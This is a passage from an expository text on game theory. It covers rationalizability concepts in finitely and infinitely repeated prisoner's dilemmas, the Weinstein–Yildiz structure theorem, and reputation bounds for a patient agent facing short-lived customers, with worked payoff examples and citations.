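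Critics had called strong rationalizability contradictory, since it seems to assume common knowledge of rationality even at points that rational agents never reach. Battigalli answers that agents need common belief in rationality only at the start of the game, but they must also have a ranked list of fallback hypotheses and always use the strongest one that fits what they have seen. The ranking determines what Bob believes at move 2, and an agent built differently might not use the same ranking.

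### Two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both agents move at the same time in each round, so Battigalli's theorem doesn't apply and we have to check the argument directly. As before, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each agent adds up its payoffs across rounds without discounting.

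With two rounds, a strategy specifies a move for the first round and a reply to each of its four possible results, which gives 32 strategies. Suppose we list these as the rows and columns of one large payoff table and look for the rationalizable ones. Ann can then justify cooperating in the first round. She may expect Bob to defect in round 1 and then reward her, cooperating in round 2 only if she cooperated in round 1. Her options against this strategy are as follows:

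| Ann's moves | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperate, cooperate | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Bob can justify the reward strategy if he is certain that Ann will always defect. He then expects never to give the reward and to get 2, the most anyone can get against constant defection. Constant defection is also a best reply to itself. Because these strategies justify one another, elimination never removes them. If Ann cooperates and then defects while Bob uses the reward strategy, Bob cooperates even in the last round.

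This happens because a best reply to Bob's initial conjecture can include any plan for events to which he gives probability zero, whereas a sequential best reply must also be optimal if those events occur, given what he then believes. If Ann cooperates in round 1, Bob's next choice is in the last round, so he gains by defecting whatever he now thinks of her. The first round of elimination therefore removes the reward strategy, along with every other strategy that would cooperate at some point it can reach in the last round.

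In the second round of elimination, Ann must be certain that Bob will defect in round 2 whatever she does in round 1. If she believes he will cooperate in round 1 with probability p, she expects a total of 3p + 1 from cooperating first and (1 + 4p) + 1 from defecting first. Defecting first is better by 1 + p, as in the one-round game. Initial rationalizability is therefore enough to predict defection in both rounds. Bob's choice in the last round doesn't depend on his beliefs about Ann, so it doesn't matter that he may believe anything about her after a surprise.

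### Three rounds

With three rounds, Bob has two decisions left after a surprise in round 1, and his beliefs matter for the first. Suppose he was certain that Ann would always defect, and he defects in round 1 while she cooperates. Under initial rationalizability, he may now believe she is a reciprocator that copies his previous move. He then expects her to defect in round 2, because he has just defected, and to do in round 3 whatever he does in round 2. He cooperates in round 2 because he expects 0 + 5 = 5 from cooperating and then defecting, but only 1 + 1 = 2 from defecting in both rounds.

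If Ann foresees this reply, she can gain by cooperating in round 1. She gets 0 in that round, 5 in round 2 when she defects while Bob cooperates, and 1 in round 3, for a total of 6. If she defects from the start, Bob sees nothing surprising and defects throughout, so she gets 3. Ann profits because Bob mistakes her for a reciprocator. Every choice is a sequential best reply to beliefs that initial rationalizability allows, since both agents start out certain that the other uses a surviving strategy.

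Ann doesn't have to be sure of Bob's reply. If she expects him to defect in round 1 and thinks there is a probability s that he will answer her cooperation by cooperating, she expects 2 + 4s from cooperating and then defecting twice. This is more than 3 if s is above 1/4.

Both agents can also cooperate until the last round. Suppose both cooperate in round 1, each certain that the other will defect. Each is surprised and may conclude that the other is a reciprocator, which would now cooperate in round 2. Each then expects 3 + 5 = 8 from cooperating once more before defecting, and 5 + 1 = 6 from defecting immediately. Both therefore cooperate in round 2 and defect in round 3, and each gets 7 in total instead of the 3 from mutual defection in every round.

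Backward rationalizability rules this out. Each agent must expect the other to choose rationally from then on, whatever has happened so far. Both will therefore defect in round 3 after any history. Since nothing they do in round 2 can change that, they also defect in round 2 after any history, and the same reasoning applies to round 1. Ann's cooperation may still surprise Bob, but he cannot infer from it that she will reciprocate.

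Strong rationalizability reaches the same prediction by requiring Bob to look for a rational explanation if Ann cooperates in round 1. As in the two-round game, the first step of elimination removes strategies that cooperate in the last round. The strategy of cooperating once and then defecting twice survives, because a rational Ann might hope for a reward. After seeing her cooperate, Bob must therefore believe that she is rational and will defect in round 3. He can't believe that she is a reciprocator, because a reciprocator would cooperate in round 3 if he cooperated in round 2. He therefore defects in round 2. The second step of elimination removes cooperation in round 2 after every history, and the third removes cooperation in round 1.

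*On non-monotonic strategic reasoning* (Catonini, 2018) shows that in finite games where all agents see every earlier move, including games with simultaneous moves, backward rationalizability allows every outcome that strong rationalizability allows. Backward rationalizability allows only constant defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, so strong rationalizability does too, however many rounds there are.

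### Longer games and shorter reasoning

Battigalli himself lists the lack of any cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma among the theory's unintuitive predictions. One reason to doubt this prediction is the number of reasoning steps it requires. Under backward rationalizability, each step rules out cooperation in only one more round, counting back from the end. In a 100-round game, agents that stop after five steps must defect in the last five rounds but could still justify cooperating in any of the first 95.

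*A non-equilibrium analysis of the finitely-repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Benoît, 1988) studies agents whose beliefs about one another need not form an equilibrium. Each agent uses a trigger strategy, cooperating until a planned round or until the other agent defects, and defecting from then on. Each has a probability distribution over the round in which the other plans to start defecting. Benoît shows that these beliefs support cooperation if they give every round at least some minimum probability.

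Suppose there are ten rounds and Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to have planned his first defection for any of them. If she defects from the start, her expected total is 13.6. Her best plan is to cooperate for seven rounds and defect from round 8, which raises her expected total to 18.5. Waiting until round 9 to defect would lower it to 18.4.

If Ann then realises that Bob has the same belief and will make the same plan, she does better to defect from round 7, and if he realises this, he should start defecting in round 6. Under common belief in rationality, this reasoning continues back to round 1. But Ann could believe that Bob is rational and still keep her belief about his plan, since he could justify starting in any of the ten rounds by some conjecture about her.

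Cooperation also depends on what the agents know about the last round. Neyman (1999), *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known*, proves that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible in equilibrium. The players in the paper always know this number to within a fixed margin and very probably know it exactly. In models of reputation, small doubts about payoffs can also support cooperation.

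Experiments with people don't fit the simplest version of the theory either. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, backward induction predicts defection from the first round, whatever the payoffs and however many rounds there are. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) combined a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with a new experiment and found that the game's parameters significantly affected how much people cooperated at first. It describes the earlier evidence on whether cooperation declines with experience as inconclusive.

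### What a forecast can guarantee

The following table lists the rounds in which each concept allows at least one agent to cooperate:

| | Two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalizability applied to whole strategies | Both rounds | All rounds |
| Initial rationalizability | None | Rounds 1 and 2 |
| Backward rationalizability | None | None |
| Strong rationalizability | None | None |

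Suppose a forecaster knows the payoffs and the number of rounds, and knows that two agents choose sequential best replies and commonly believe this at the start. These facts guarantee defection in both rounds of a two-round game, but only in the last round of a three-round game. To be sure of more defection than that, the forecaster needs to know how the agents revise their beliefs after a surprise. It would be enough to know that they always expect rational choices from then on, or that they always look for the most sophisticated explanation of what they have seen.

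Records of ordinary play may not show how an agent responds to unexpected cooperation, because agents that defect from the start never face it. A developer could find out by having a test agent cooperate in the first of three rounds and seeing what the other agent does in the second. If the tested agent defects in the first round but responds to cooperation by cooperating more than a quarter of the time, a purely self-interested opponent that learned this would do better to cooperate in the first round than to defect throughout.

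## What can be predicted when play has no fixed end?

Backward induction starts from the last round, so agents cannot use it if they never know which round is last. A discount factor can represent either impatience or this uncertainty about when play will end. If an encounter continues after each round with probability 0.9, an agent that cares equally about every round it plays should give the next round 0.9 times the weight of the current one.

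### Cooperation under threat

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent using the grim trigger strategy cooperates until either agent defects, and then defects forever. Suppose Bob uses it. If Ann always cooperates, she gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ). If she defects now, she gets 5 in this round and at most 1 in every later one, which is worth at most 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both values by 1 − δ gives 3 and 5 − 4δ, so cooperating is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. When δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth at most 14.

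The threat to defect forever is credible because, after a defection, each agent expects the other to defect forever, and the best reply to that is to defect. Two grim-trigger agents are therefore in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning their strategies form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history. Two agents that always defect are also in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, whatever the discount factor.

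Less equal arrangements are also possible. With δ = 0.9, Ann and Bob could alternate between rounds in which both cooperate and rounds in which only Ann defects, and switch to permanent defection if either departs from this pattern. Bob accepts the bad rounds because permanent defection would be worse for him. If they start with mutual cooperation, Ann averages 3.95 per round and Bob 1.58. (The average here is 1 − δ times the discounted total, so a constant payoff of 3 has an average of 3.)

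The folk theorem describes the full range of such arrangements. A pair of average payoffs is feasible if it is a weighted average of the payoff pairs in the one-round game. It is individually rational if each agent gets more than its minmax payoff, which is the most it can get when the other agent tries to minimize its payoff. In the version that Weinstein and Yildiz (2013) use in *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games*, for every pair in the interior of the feasible and individually rational range, there is a discount factor above which some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives exactly those averages. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent's minmax payoff is 1, and if the agents are patient enough, Ann's average could be anything between 1 and 4⅓.

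### Expected and realised payoffs

Rationalizability allows still more outcomes. Suppose δ is 0.9 and Ann plays grim trigger because she expects Bob to play it too, while Bob always defects because he expects Ann to do the same. Each strategy is a best reply to itself, so both are rationalizable. Ann expects a total of 30, but she gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Her total is 9, less than the 10 she could have guaranteed herself by always defecting.

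In an equilibrium, the agents' expectations are correct, so each agent gets at least its minmax payoff. When expectations can be wrong, an agent still expects at least that much but may get less. Ann would never choose a strategy from which she expected an average below 1, because she could do better by always defecting, but her realised average here is 0.9.

She can lose much more than this. After Bob's first defection, Ann may come to believe that he will cooperate from now on as long as she does. She cooperates, he defects again, and she forms the same belief about the next round. If this continues, she gets 0 forever, although each of her moves is a best reply to what she believes at the time.

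Stricter solution concepts do not help here. Under backward rationalizability, Ann must expect Bob to choose rationally from now on, but it can be rational for him to start cooperating. Strong rationalizability also requires her to explain his past defections, but she can suppose that he expected her to defect each time. When δ is at least 1/2, each of the four combinations of moves can begin some subgame-perfect equilibrium, so agents that wrongly predict each other's move in every round can justify any sequence of moves, however long. Ruling this out requires an assumption that connects an agent's beliefs to what the other agent actually does. Theories of learning and payoff bounds for patient agents both provide one.

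### Types and their rationalizable actions

When a game has many equilibria, economists usually apply a refinement, an extra criterion that selects some of them, such as the most efficient ones. Refinements normally assume that the payoffs are common knowledge. To check whether their predictions still hold when there is slight doubt about this assumption, we need a version of rationalizability for agents that may be unsure of the payoffs.

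An agent's first-order belief is about the payoffs, its second-order belief is about the payoffs and the other agents' first-order beliefs, and so on. A type contains this whole hierarchy. *Interim correlated rationalizability* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2007) defines which actions each type can justify by applying the elimination rounds of ordinary rationalizability to each type separately. An action survives a round only if it is a best reply to some belief about the payoffs and the other agents' types and actions. This belief must agree with what the type already believes about payoffs and types, and it can give positive probability to another agent's action only if that action remains for that agent's type.

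The concept is called "correlated" because this condition lets Ann believe that Bob's action is related to the true payoffs in a way that his type doesn't explain. Dekel and colleagues prove that types with the same hierarchy of beliefs have the same rationalizable actions, and that the concept captures common certainty of rationality. In a repeated game, an "action" is a plan for what to do after every possible history.

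### How a doubt spreads

The economist Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game shows how much the higher orders of belief can matter. In the version that Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) use in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, two agents each decide whether to attack:

| | Bob: Attack | Bob: Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Attack** | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
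| **Ann: Wait** | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

If it is common knowledge that θ is 0.4, both actions are rationalizable, and attacking is better for an agent that thinks the probability that the other will attack is above 0.6.

Suppose instead that θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4, and only Ann learns which. If it is 0.4, her computer sends Bob a message. Each computer automatically answers every message it receives, but each message is lost with probability 1/2, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Then the agents choose.

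If θ is −0.4, Ann waits, because attacking would lose her at least 0.4. If Bob has received nothing, either θ is −0.4, which had probability 1/2, or the first message was lost, which had probability 1/4. He therefore thinks there is a 2/3 chance that θ is −0.4 and Ann is waiting. Attacking would give him at most (2/3)(−1.4) + (1/3)(0.4) = −0.8, so he waits. If Ann sent a message and got no answer, she knows that θ is 0.4, but her message is twice as likely to have been lost as Bob's answer. She therefore thinks there is at least a 2/3 chance that Bob received nothing and is waiting, so she waits too. The same argument applies after any number of messages.

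If we replace −0.4 with 1.2, every type attacks instead. Attacking is always better when θ is 1.2, so Ann attacks in that case. Bob then attacks if he has received no message, and the same reasoning extends to every other type. Once Ann has sent or received a total of 21 messages, she knows in both versions that θ is 0.4, knows that Bob knows it, and so on through 21 levels. Yet her only rationalizable action is to wait in the first version and to attack in the second, even though the two differ only in a value of θ that she has ruled out.

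Each elimination in this chain depends on the one before. *Direct Representations for Interim Correlated Rationalizability* (Gossner and Veiel, 2026) analyses a version of the e-mail game in which every type has the same surviving actions, but an analyst who recorded only this result and repeated the elimination would predict a larger set of actions. The effect also isn't limited to two agents. *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games* (Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues, 2025) reproduces it in a population so large that no single agent affects the total.

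### The structure theorem

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that something similar can happen in any game with finitely many players and actions, provided that every action is strictly dominant under some payoffs the agents might consider. For any type from a finite model and any of its rationalizable actions, there is another type for which that action is the only rationalizable one. The two types' beliefs can be arbitrarily close at as many orders as an analyst chooses. The action remains the only rationalizable one if the new type's beliefs change slightly.

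Their proof constructs the new type one order of belief at a time. Suppose an action is Ann's only best reply when she thinks Bob will choose Left with probability 0.7 and Right with probability 0.3. The proof instead has her believe that, with probability 0.7, Bob is a type that thinks Left is dominant, and otherwise he is a type that thinks Right is dominant. This changes her belief about what Bob believes but not her belief about the payoffs. She can now hold only one conjecture about his action, so she has only one best reply. Repeating the step with these new types leaves her second-order belief unchanged too, and each further repetition preserves one more order. If an action is only tied for best, the proof first breaks the tie by slightly raising the probability of payoffs that favour it.

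Suppose a researcher uses a refinement to predict that Ann will attack, although waiting is also rationalizable for her. No matter how precisely the researcher measures finitely many orders of Ann's beliefs, her full beliefs may fit those measurements and still make waiting her only rationalizable action. Any refinement would then have to predict that she waits. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that a refinement's robust predictions are exactly those that hold for every rationalizable strategy, so the researcher could have made them without the refinement.

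### Extending the result to endless games

The 2007 theorem does not apply directly to repeated games. A plan for a whole repeated game can't be strictly dominant, because some parts of it may never be used. The economist Yi-Chun Chen solved this problem for finite games. A game with no last round also has uncountably many plans, which breaks a technical step in the proof. The 2013 paper deals with this by requiring games to be continuous at infinity, meaning that for any margin, there is a number of moves after which nothing can change anyone's payoff by more than that margin. In the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9, play after round 44 can change an agent's average by less than 0.05. Games in which agents care only about their long-run average, with no discounting, do not meet the condition.

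Weinstein and Yildiz first show that any rationalizable plan can be made uniquely rationalizable for any finite number of rounds. They illustrate a strange feature of this result with the twice-repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last move, is rationalizable there if we apply best replies to whole strategies. There is therefore a type, with beliefs arbitrarily close to common knowledge of the dilemma's payoffs, that must play tit-for-tat. If two agents of this type meet, they cooperate in both rounds. But each starts out almost certain that it will defect in round 2, because it is almost certain that defection will then be better. It cooperates in round 2 only because the other agent's unexpected cooperation changes its beliefs about its own payoffs. An earlier draft, *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability in Infinite-Horizon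 Games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2011), calls this sort of perturbation "to some extent unconvincing".

Their stronger result avoids this gap between expected and realised play. For any Nash equilibrium of a game that is continuous at infinity, each agent has a nearby type that must play its equilibrium strategy and is almost certain that the equilibrium outcome will occur. (Plans that always lead to the same outcome count as one plan.) Only Nash equilibria can be supported in this way.

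Grim trigger illustrates the construction. It starts with a type of each agent, possibly with very unusual beliefs about payoffs, for which grim trigger is the only rationalizable plan. At level 1, Ann gives probability 0.99 to the payoffs being those of the prisoner's dilemma and Bob being his starting type. She spreads the remaining 0.01 according to her own starting type's beliefs. In the likely case, Bob plays grim trigger, and playing it herself is a best reply, though other plans, such as always cooperating, do equally well. In the unlikely case, only grim trigger is best, so it is her only best reply overall. At level 2, Ann gives probability 0.99 to the same payoffs and a level-1 Bob, who must also play grim trigger, so the argument repeats. With enough levels and a small enough probability in place of 0.01, Ann's beliefs are as close as we like to common knowledge that the payoffs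 are those of the prisoner's dilemma.

The same construction works for permanent defection. Ann could be a type that must play grim trigger and Bob a type that must always defect, with both types arbitrarily close to common knowledge of the payoffs. Ann then cooperates in the first round while Bob defects, and both defect in every later round, which is the only rationalizable outcome even though neither player expected it.

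### An unrefinable folk theorem

The folk theorem says that, for patient agents, every payoff pair in the interior of the feasible and individually rational range comes from some equilibrium. The stronger structure theorem implies that, for any chosen margin, there are nearby types for which that equilibrium is the only rationalizable outcome and which expect payoffs within that margin of the pair. Weinstein and Yildiz call this an unrefinable folk theorem. No criterion for choosing among the equilibria can robustly exclude any of these payoffs, because each equilibrium is the only one that some types near the original game can play. The ordinary folk theorem alone doesn't rule out such a criterion.

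An obvious objection is that the starting types may have absurd payoffs, such as a reward for following one exact plan. Weinstein and Yildiz therefore prove another version in which it stays common knowledge that the agents are playing a repeated game with a given discount factor. Only the payoffs of a single round are uncertain. The conclusion then covers any chosen finite number of rounds. In the twice-repeated dilemma, they build a nearby type that must play tit-for-tat as follows:

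1. Some agents believe that cooperating is always better for them, so they cooperate in both rounds whatever happens.
2. An agent that is sure of the dilemma's payoffs, and expects the other agent not to react to its moves, always defects. So does one that is also sure of the payoffs and almost sure that it faces such a defector, but leaves a small probability that it faces an agent from step 1.
3. Another agent also expects to face a defector, but leaves a small probability that cooperation is better for both and that the other agent always cooperates. It defects in round 1. If it then sees cooperation, it concludes that the unlikely case is true and cooperates in round 2. Otherwise it defects.
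4. An agent that expects to meet the kind described in step 3 gains by cooperating first, because it expects 0 + 5 from cooperating and then defecting, and only 1 + 1 from defecting twice. If it has the same small doubt about the payoffs, it also cooperates in round 2 after seeing cooperation, so it plays tit-for-tat.

Defection can still be predicted in the prisoner's dilemma when agents are impatient enough. Cooperating lowers an agent's current payoff by at least 1 and can raise its payoff in each later round by at most 4, the difference between 5 and 1. With discount factor δ, these later gains are worth at most 4δ/(1 − δ), which is below 1 when δ is below 1/5. Agents this impatient defect in every round under common belief in rationality. Weinstein and Yildiz report that outcomes excluded by interim correlated rationalizability stay excluded for nearby types if the repeated-game structure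 and discount factor remain common knowledge. The prediction that these agents defect through any fixed number of rounds therefore holds even with small doubts about the payoffs.

### A bargaining example

The result is more surprising in Rubinstein's bargaining model, where subgame perfection seemed to give a clear answer. Ann proposes a division of a dollar, and Bob accepts or rejects it. If he rejects it, he makes the next proposal, and they keep alternating until they agree. Each round of delay multiplies the value of the dollar by δ. If they can divide the dollar in any proportion, the game has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which Ann immediately gets 1/(1 + δ), or about 53 cents when δ = 0.9.

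When two agents bargain over a dollar, any division at any date can occur in some Nash equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Bob each demand the whole dollar and reject every offer until the fifth proposal. Ann then offers Bob 90 cents, the only offer he will accept. Neither can gain by deviating, because the other would reject any other offer that left the deviator some money. This equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because it relies on threats that would be irrational to carry out, such as rejecting a generous early offer.

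Weinstein and Yildiz apply their theorem to a version of the bargaining game with finitely many possible divisions. For every division and date, there are player types arbitrarily close to common knowledge of the original payoffs whose only rationalizable plans lead to agreement on that division at that date. Both players are almost certain of this outcome. Subgame perfection can't rule it out for these types, because they have no other rationalizable plan.

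### Can the nearby types be ruled out?

The theorems show that such types exist, but not that anyone is likely to encounter one. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that the types they construct are complicated and hard to relate to economic quantities, though simpler ones sometimes suffice. Penta (2013) argues in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* that dropping all common knowledge about payoffs is a needlessly demanding test in many settings. If everyone knows that no agent has payoffs that make attacking the best choice whatever the other does, the reasoning that leads every type in the e-mail game to attack cannot start.

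Another way to exclude types is to ask how the agents came to have their beliefs. In both e-mail games, θ initially had a 1/2 chance of not being 0.4. The economists Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris consider only situations in which the original payoffs were very likely from the outset. Weinstein and Yildiz point out that, by that standard, small doubts can make waiting the only rationalizable action but cannot make attacking the only one. But they add that agents often have no shared starting point from which to measure such probabilities. This seems true of agents from separate developers, but less so of agents drawn from a known population.

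Chassang and Takahashi (2011), in *Robustness to incomplete information in repeated games*, extend the approach of Kajii and Morris to repeated play. They assume that agents' private information is independent from round to round, so agents learn nothing about later payoffs from a surprising move. Roughly, an equilibrium passes their test if, in every round, each agent's move would still be best if the other were equally likely to make either move, counting the effect on later rounds. With grim trigger, an agent that cooperates against such an opponent loses 1.5 now and gains δ/(1 − δ) later, so grim trigger passes when δ is above 0.6 instead of 0.5. Chassang and Takahashi still obtain a folk theorem, under stronger conditions on how well agents can identify who deviated. The independence assumption suits random glitches better than a hidden objective that persists from round to round.

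Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021) point out in *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* that, under the assumption that any plan could be dominant, an agent can find a rational explanation for any move, so the sharper concepts of strong and backward rationalizability exclude nothing beyond what interim rationalizability already does. They also study agents that disagree slightly about which payoffs are possible at all. Such disagreements can overturn the predictions of strong rationalizability, but not those of backward rationalizability.

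A developer can't exclude the troublesome types by testing agents' beliefs to any finite depth, since the constructed types can match the ordinary ones to that depth. The developer would need to know which payoffs the agents could have, and that this is common knowledge among them. Public certification of the agents' objectives might provide such knowledge, if every agent trusted it and knew that the others did. But even if the payoffs were common knowledge, both grim trigger and permanent defection would remain rationalizable for patient agents. To predict which strategy an agent will use, the developer would still need to know what that agent expects the others to do.

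## Can a patient agent rely on its reputation?

When play has no fixed end, almost any behavior by patient agents is consistent with common belief in rationality. Predictions become much sharper if the other agents think one agent might be committed to a fixed action. This reputation argument works best when one long-lived agent meets a series of agents that each play only once.

Suppose Ann runs a service and a new customer arrives every round. The customer pays 3 for the premium version or 1 for the basic one. At the same time, Ann decides whether to make an effort, which costs her 1. The premium version is a good buy only if she does:

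| | Customer: Premium | Customer: Basic |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: No effort** | 3, −7 | 1, 0 |

A customer who believes Ann will make an effort with probability p expects 3p − 7(1 − p) = 10p − 7 from Premium, and buys it if p is above 0.7. Ann's payoff is 1 higher if she makes no effort, whatever the customer buys. In a single meeting, she would therefore make no effort, the customer would buy Basic, and she would get 1. If she could commit to making an effort, the customer would buy Premium and she would get 2. An agent's Stackelberg action is the action it would most like to commit to, and its Stackelberg payoff is the payoff it would get by doing so.

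Ann cannot bind herself, but suppose each customer sees what she did in earlier rounds. If the game is common knowledge, a folk theorem applies, so a patient Ann might average anything between 1 and 2 in equilibrium (Manea, *Reputation*, 2016). Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, show that if customers give even a small positive probability to a committed type, which always takes the Stackelberg action, an ordinary Ann does better. Her payoff in every Nash equilibrium then exceeds a bound that converges to her Stackelberg payoff as her discount factor approaches 1.

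### Counting the bad rounds

Suppose customers initially give the committed type probability 0.01, and an ordinary Ann imitates it by making an effort every round. Let p₁ be the probability they give to effort in round 1, p₂ the probability they give to effort in round 2 after seeing it in round 1, and so on. The probability they initially give to effort in all of the first n rounds is then p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. This product is always at least 0.01, because the committed type always makes an effort.

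A customer buys Basic only if p is 0.7 or less, so after k Basic purchases the product is at most 0.7ᵏ. Since 0.7ᵏ must be at least 0.01, k is at most ln 0.01 / ln 0.7 = 12.9. At most 12 customers therefore buy Basic, however long play lasts. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Each time customers see effort, they divide the committed type's probability by the p they had given to effort. After 12 Basic purchases, this probability is at least 0.01/0.7¹², or 0.72, so the next customer buys Premium.

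The worst case for Ann is that all 12 bad rounds come first. Those rounds then carry a share 1 − δ¹² of the total weight, or about 11 percent when δ is 0.99. She gets 0 instead of 2 in those rounds, so she averages at least 1.77. With δ = 0.999 the loss is about 1 percent. With δ = 0.9 it is 72 percent, and she does better to make no effort, which guarantees her 1. If the initial probability is 1 in 10,000, the limit rises only to 25 rounds.

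Customers need not become convinced that Ann is committed. If they think an ordinary Ann would also make an effort, they buy Premium from the start and learn nothing about her type. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* (2024), they eventually come to expect the action and so respond to it, but this requires that they can see it. Levine and Fudenberg note that the bound needs modifying when moves in a round are not simultaneous, because different strategies may then look the same. If Ann chose only after a premium order, customers who bought Basic would never find out what she would have done, so every customer could keep buying Basic without seeing anything surprising.

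Software agents can realistically be committed, since a developer can deploy a program that follows one fixed rule. But developers also replace programs. Suppose customers think a committed agent has a 1 percent chance each round of losing its rule in an update. After n rounds, the product then only has to be above 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ, which allows about three more bad rounds in every hundred.

### The same bound without equilibrium

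The count requires customers to choose best replies, give the committed type at least probability 0.01, and make the same forecasts as one another. Nobody has to predict Ann's strategy correctly. In a Nash equilibrium, customers' forecasts agree because they all hold the same, correct conjecture about an ordinary Ann. *A 'Reputation' Refinement without Equilibrium* (Watson, 1993) replaces equilibrium with a weak form of rationalizability and two restrictions on beliefs. First, the probabilities that customers give to the committed type must have a uniform lower bound. If each customer gave it half the probability that the previous one did, no fixed limit on the number of bad rounds would hold for all of them. Second, the customers' beliefs must not be too dispersed.

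Battigalli and Watson (1997) address this second issue in *On 'Reputation' Refinements with Heterogeneous Beliefs*. As an extreme case, suppose every customer gives probability 0.01 to the committed type and 0.99 to a type that makes an effort until that customer arrives and then stops. The fifth customer expects Ann to stop in round 5, and the sixth expects her to stop in round 6. Each customer expected all the earlier effort, so seeing it doesn't change their beliefs, and they buy Basic. Ann can therefore make an effort forever without selling a single premium service.

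These conjectures are consistent with rationality. Ann might well plan to stop in round 5 if she thought that customers up to then would buy Premium only if her record was unbroken, and that later customers would buy Basic whatever she did.

Milder disagreement raises the limit but does not remove it. Suppose that, given the same record, every customer's forecast is within 0.1 of what the first customer would have forecast. Each bad round then has a probability of at most 0.8 under the first customer's conjecture, so there are at most 20 bad rounds (ln 0.01 / ln 0.8, rounded down). If forecasts could differ by 0.3, the argument would set no limit. An agent may therefore gain little from a public record of its conduct if customers from separate developers extrapolate from that record in very different ways.

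The guarantee also lasts only while Ann keeps imitating the committed type. If she believes that customers meet both restrictions, she expects at least the bound from whatever strategy she chooses, but she may be wrong about how customers will respond. For example, if she skips her effort once because she thinks customers will forgive it, they will assign zero probability to her being the committed type, and she may end up with much less than the bound.

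### Noisy evidence

Customers often see only the results of effort. Suppose each round produces a public rating, which is good with probability 0.9 if Ann makes an effort and 0.5 if she doesn't. The count still works if we add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. If the initial probability is 0.01, the total surprise can be at most ln 100 = 4.6. When effort is visible, each bad round uses up at least ln(1/0.7) = 0.36 of that total.

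With ratings, a customer who thinks effort has probability 0.7 expects a good rating with probability 0.78, which is hard to tell apart from 0.9. On average, such a round uses up only 0.9 ln(0.9/0.78) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.22) = 0.05, the relative entropy between the two rating distributions. The expected number of bad rounds can therefore be as high as 92. To keep her loss below 10 percent, Ann now needs a discount factor of about 0.999.

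In *The fragility of reputation effects*, Vong (2026) studies what happens if customers are also slightly wrong about the committed type. The firm in Vong's example has the same payoffs as Ann. If customers know that she is ordinary, a patient Ann can get at most 1.75 in equilibrium with these ratings, because customers must sometimes punish her for bad ratings that occur despite her effort. If there is a small chance that she is committed and customers have correct beliefs about the ratings, she gets nearly 2.

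Now suppose customers think that a committed provider would get good ratings 91 percent of the time, although even constant effort produces only 90 percent. Vong concludes that the benefit of reputation disappears, however small the error, and that a patient Ann gets at most 1.75 in every equilibrium. No behaviour can produce the ratings customers expect from a committed provider, so if an ordinary Ann follows her equilibrium strategy, her record fits that strategy better than it fits the committed type. Customers gradually rule out that she is committed.

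Ann can still build a reputation if some behaviour would produce the ratings that customers expect from the committed type. Suppose the committed type makes an effort 80 percent of the time, which yields 82 percent good ratings, but customers expect 83 percent. Making an effort 82.5 percent of the time would yield 83 percent, so Ann can build a reputation for doing that.

Vong's claim of a complete collapse is hard to reconcile with the counting argument. If Ann always makes an effort, the customers' error adds only about 0.0006 per round to the total surprise allowed, while each bad round uses up nearly 0.05, so in the long run bad rounds can make up little more than 1 percent of all rounds. A patient Ann could secure about 1.97 by always making an effort, so she would not settle for 1.75. Customers gradually dismiss the possibility that she is committed to effort while they expect effort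 anyway. But if they stop expecting it and she continues, that possibility soon becomes credible again.

One step in Vong's proof also seems to apply to a case where its conclusion is false. Vong infers the ceiling of 1.75 because customers' average loss from misjudging an ordinary Ann vanishes as she becomes more patient. But that loss also vanishes when customers have correct beliefs about the ratings, and Ann then gets nearly 2. The claim of a complete collapse therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it.

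Large errors in customers' expectations are dangerous on either account. If customers thought a committed provider would get 99 percent good ratings, the counting argument would guarantee Ann nothing. If they thought a committed provider would never get a bad rating, the first one would convince them that Ann was not committed. An agent judged by its results therefore needs others to know how often careful work fails, and a developer who advertises the agent as perfect may destroy its reputation.

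### When both agents are long-lived

A customer who plays once acts on its forecast immediately, but a long-lived agent may have reason to wait. In the format game, matching on B gives Ann 2 and Bob 1, and matching on A gives the reverse. Suppose Ann always chooses B, but Bob assigns probability 0.01 to her being committed to B and 0.99 to her giving in after 50 rounds. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99, he expects about 1.2 per round from holding out for A and 1 from accepting B now. He therefore holds out for 50 rounds, correctly predicting her choice each time. Limiting how many times Ann can surprise him therefore doesn't limit how long he waits between surprises.

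The prediction also depends more on which commitments the agents consider possible, as Weinstein and Yildiz (2016) point out in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Stackelberg action is to defect, and allowing for a type that always defects changes nothing important, but allowing for one that plays tit-for-tat can lead to cooperation in nearly every round, even when both agents know which round is last.

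### Cooperation before a known last round

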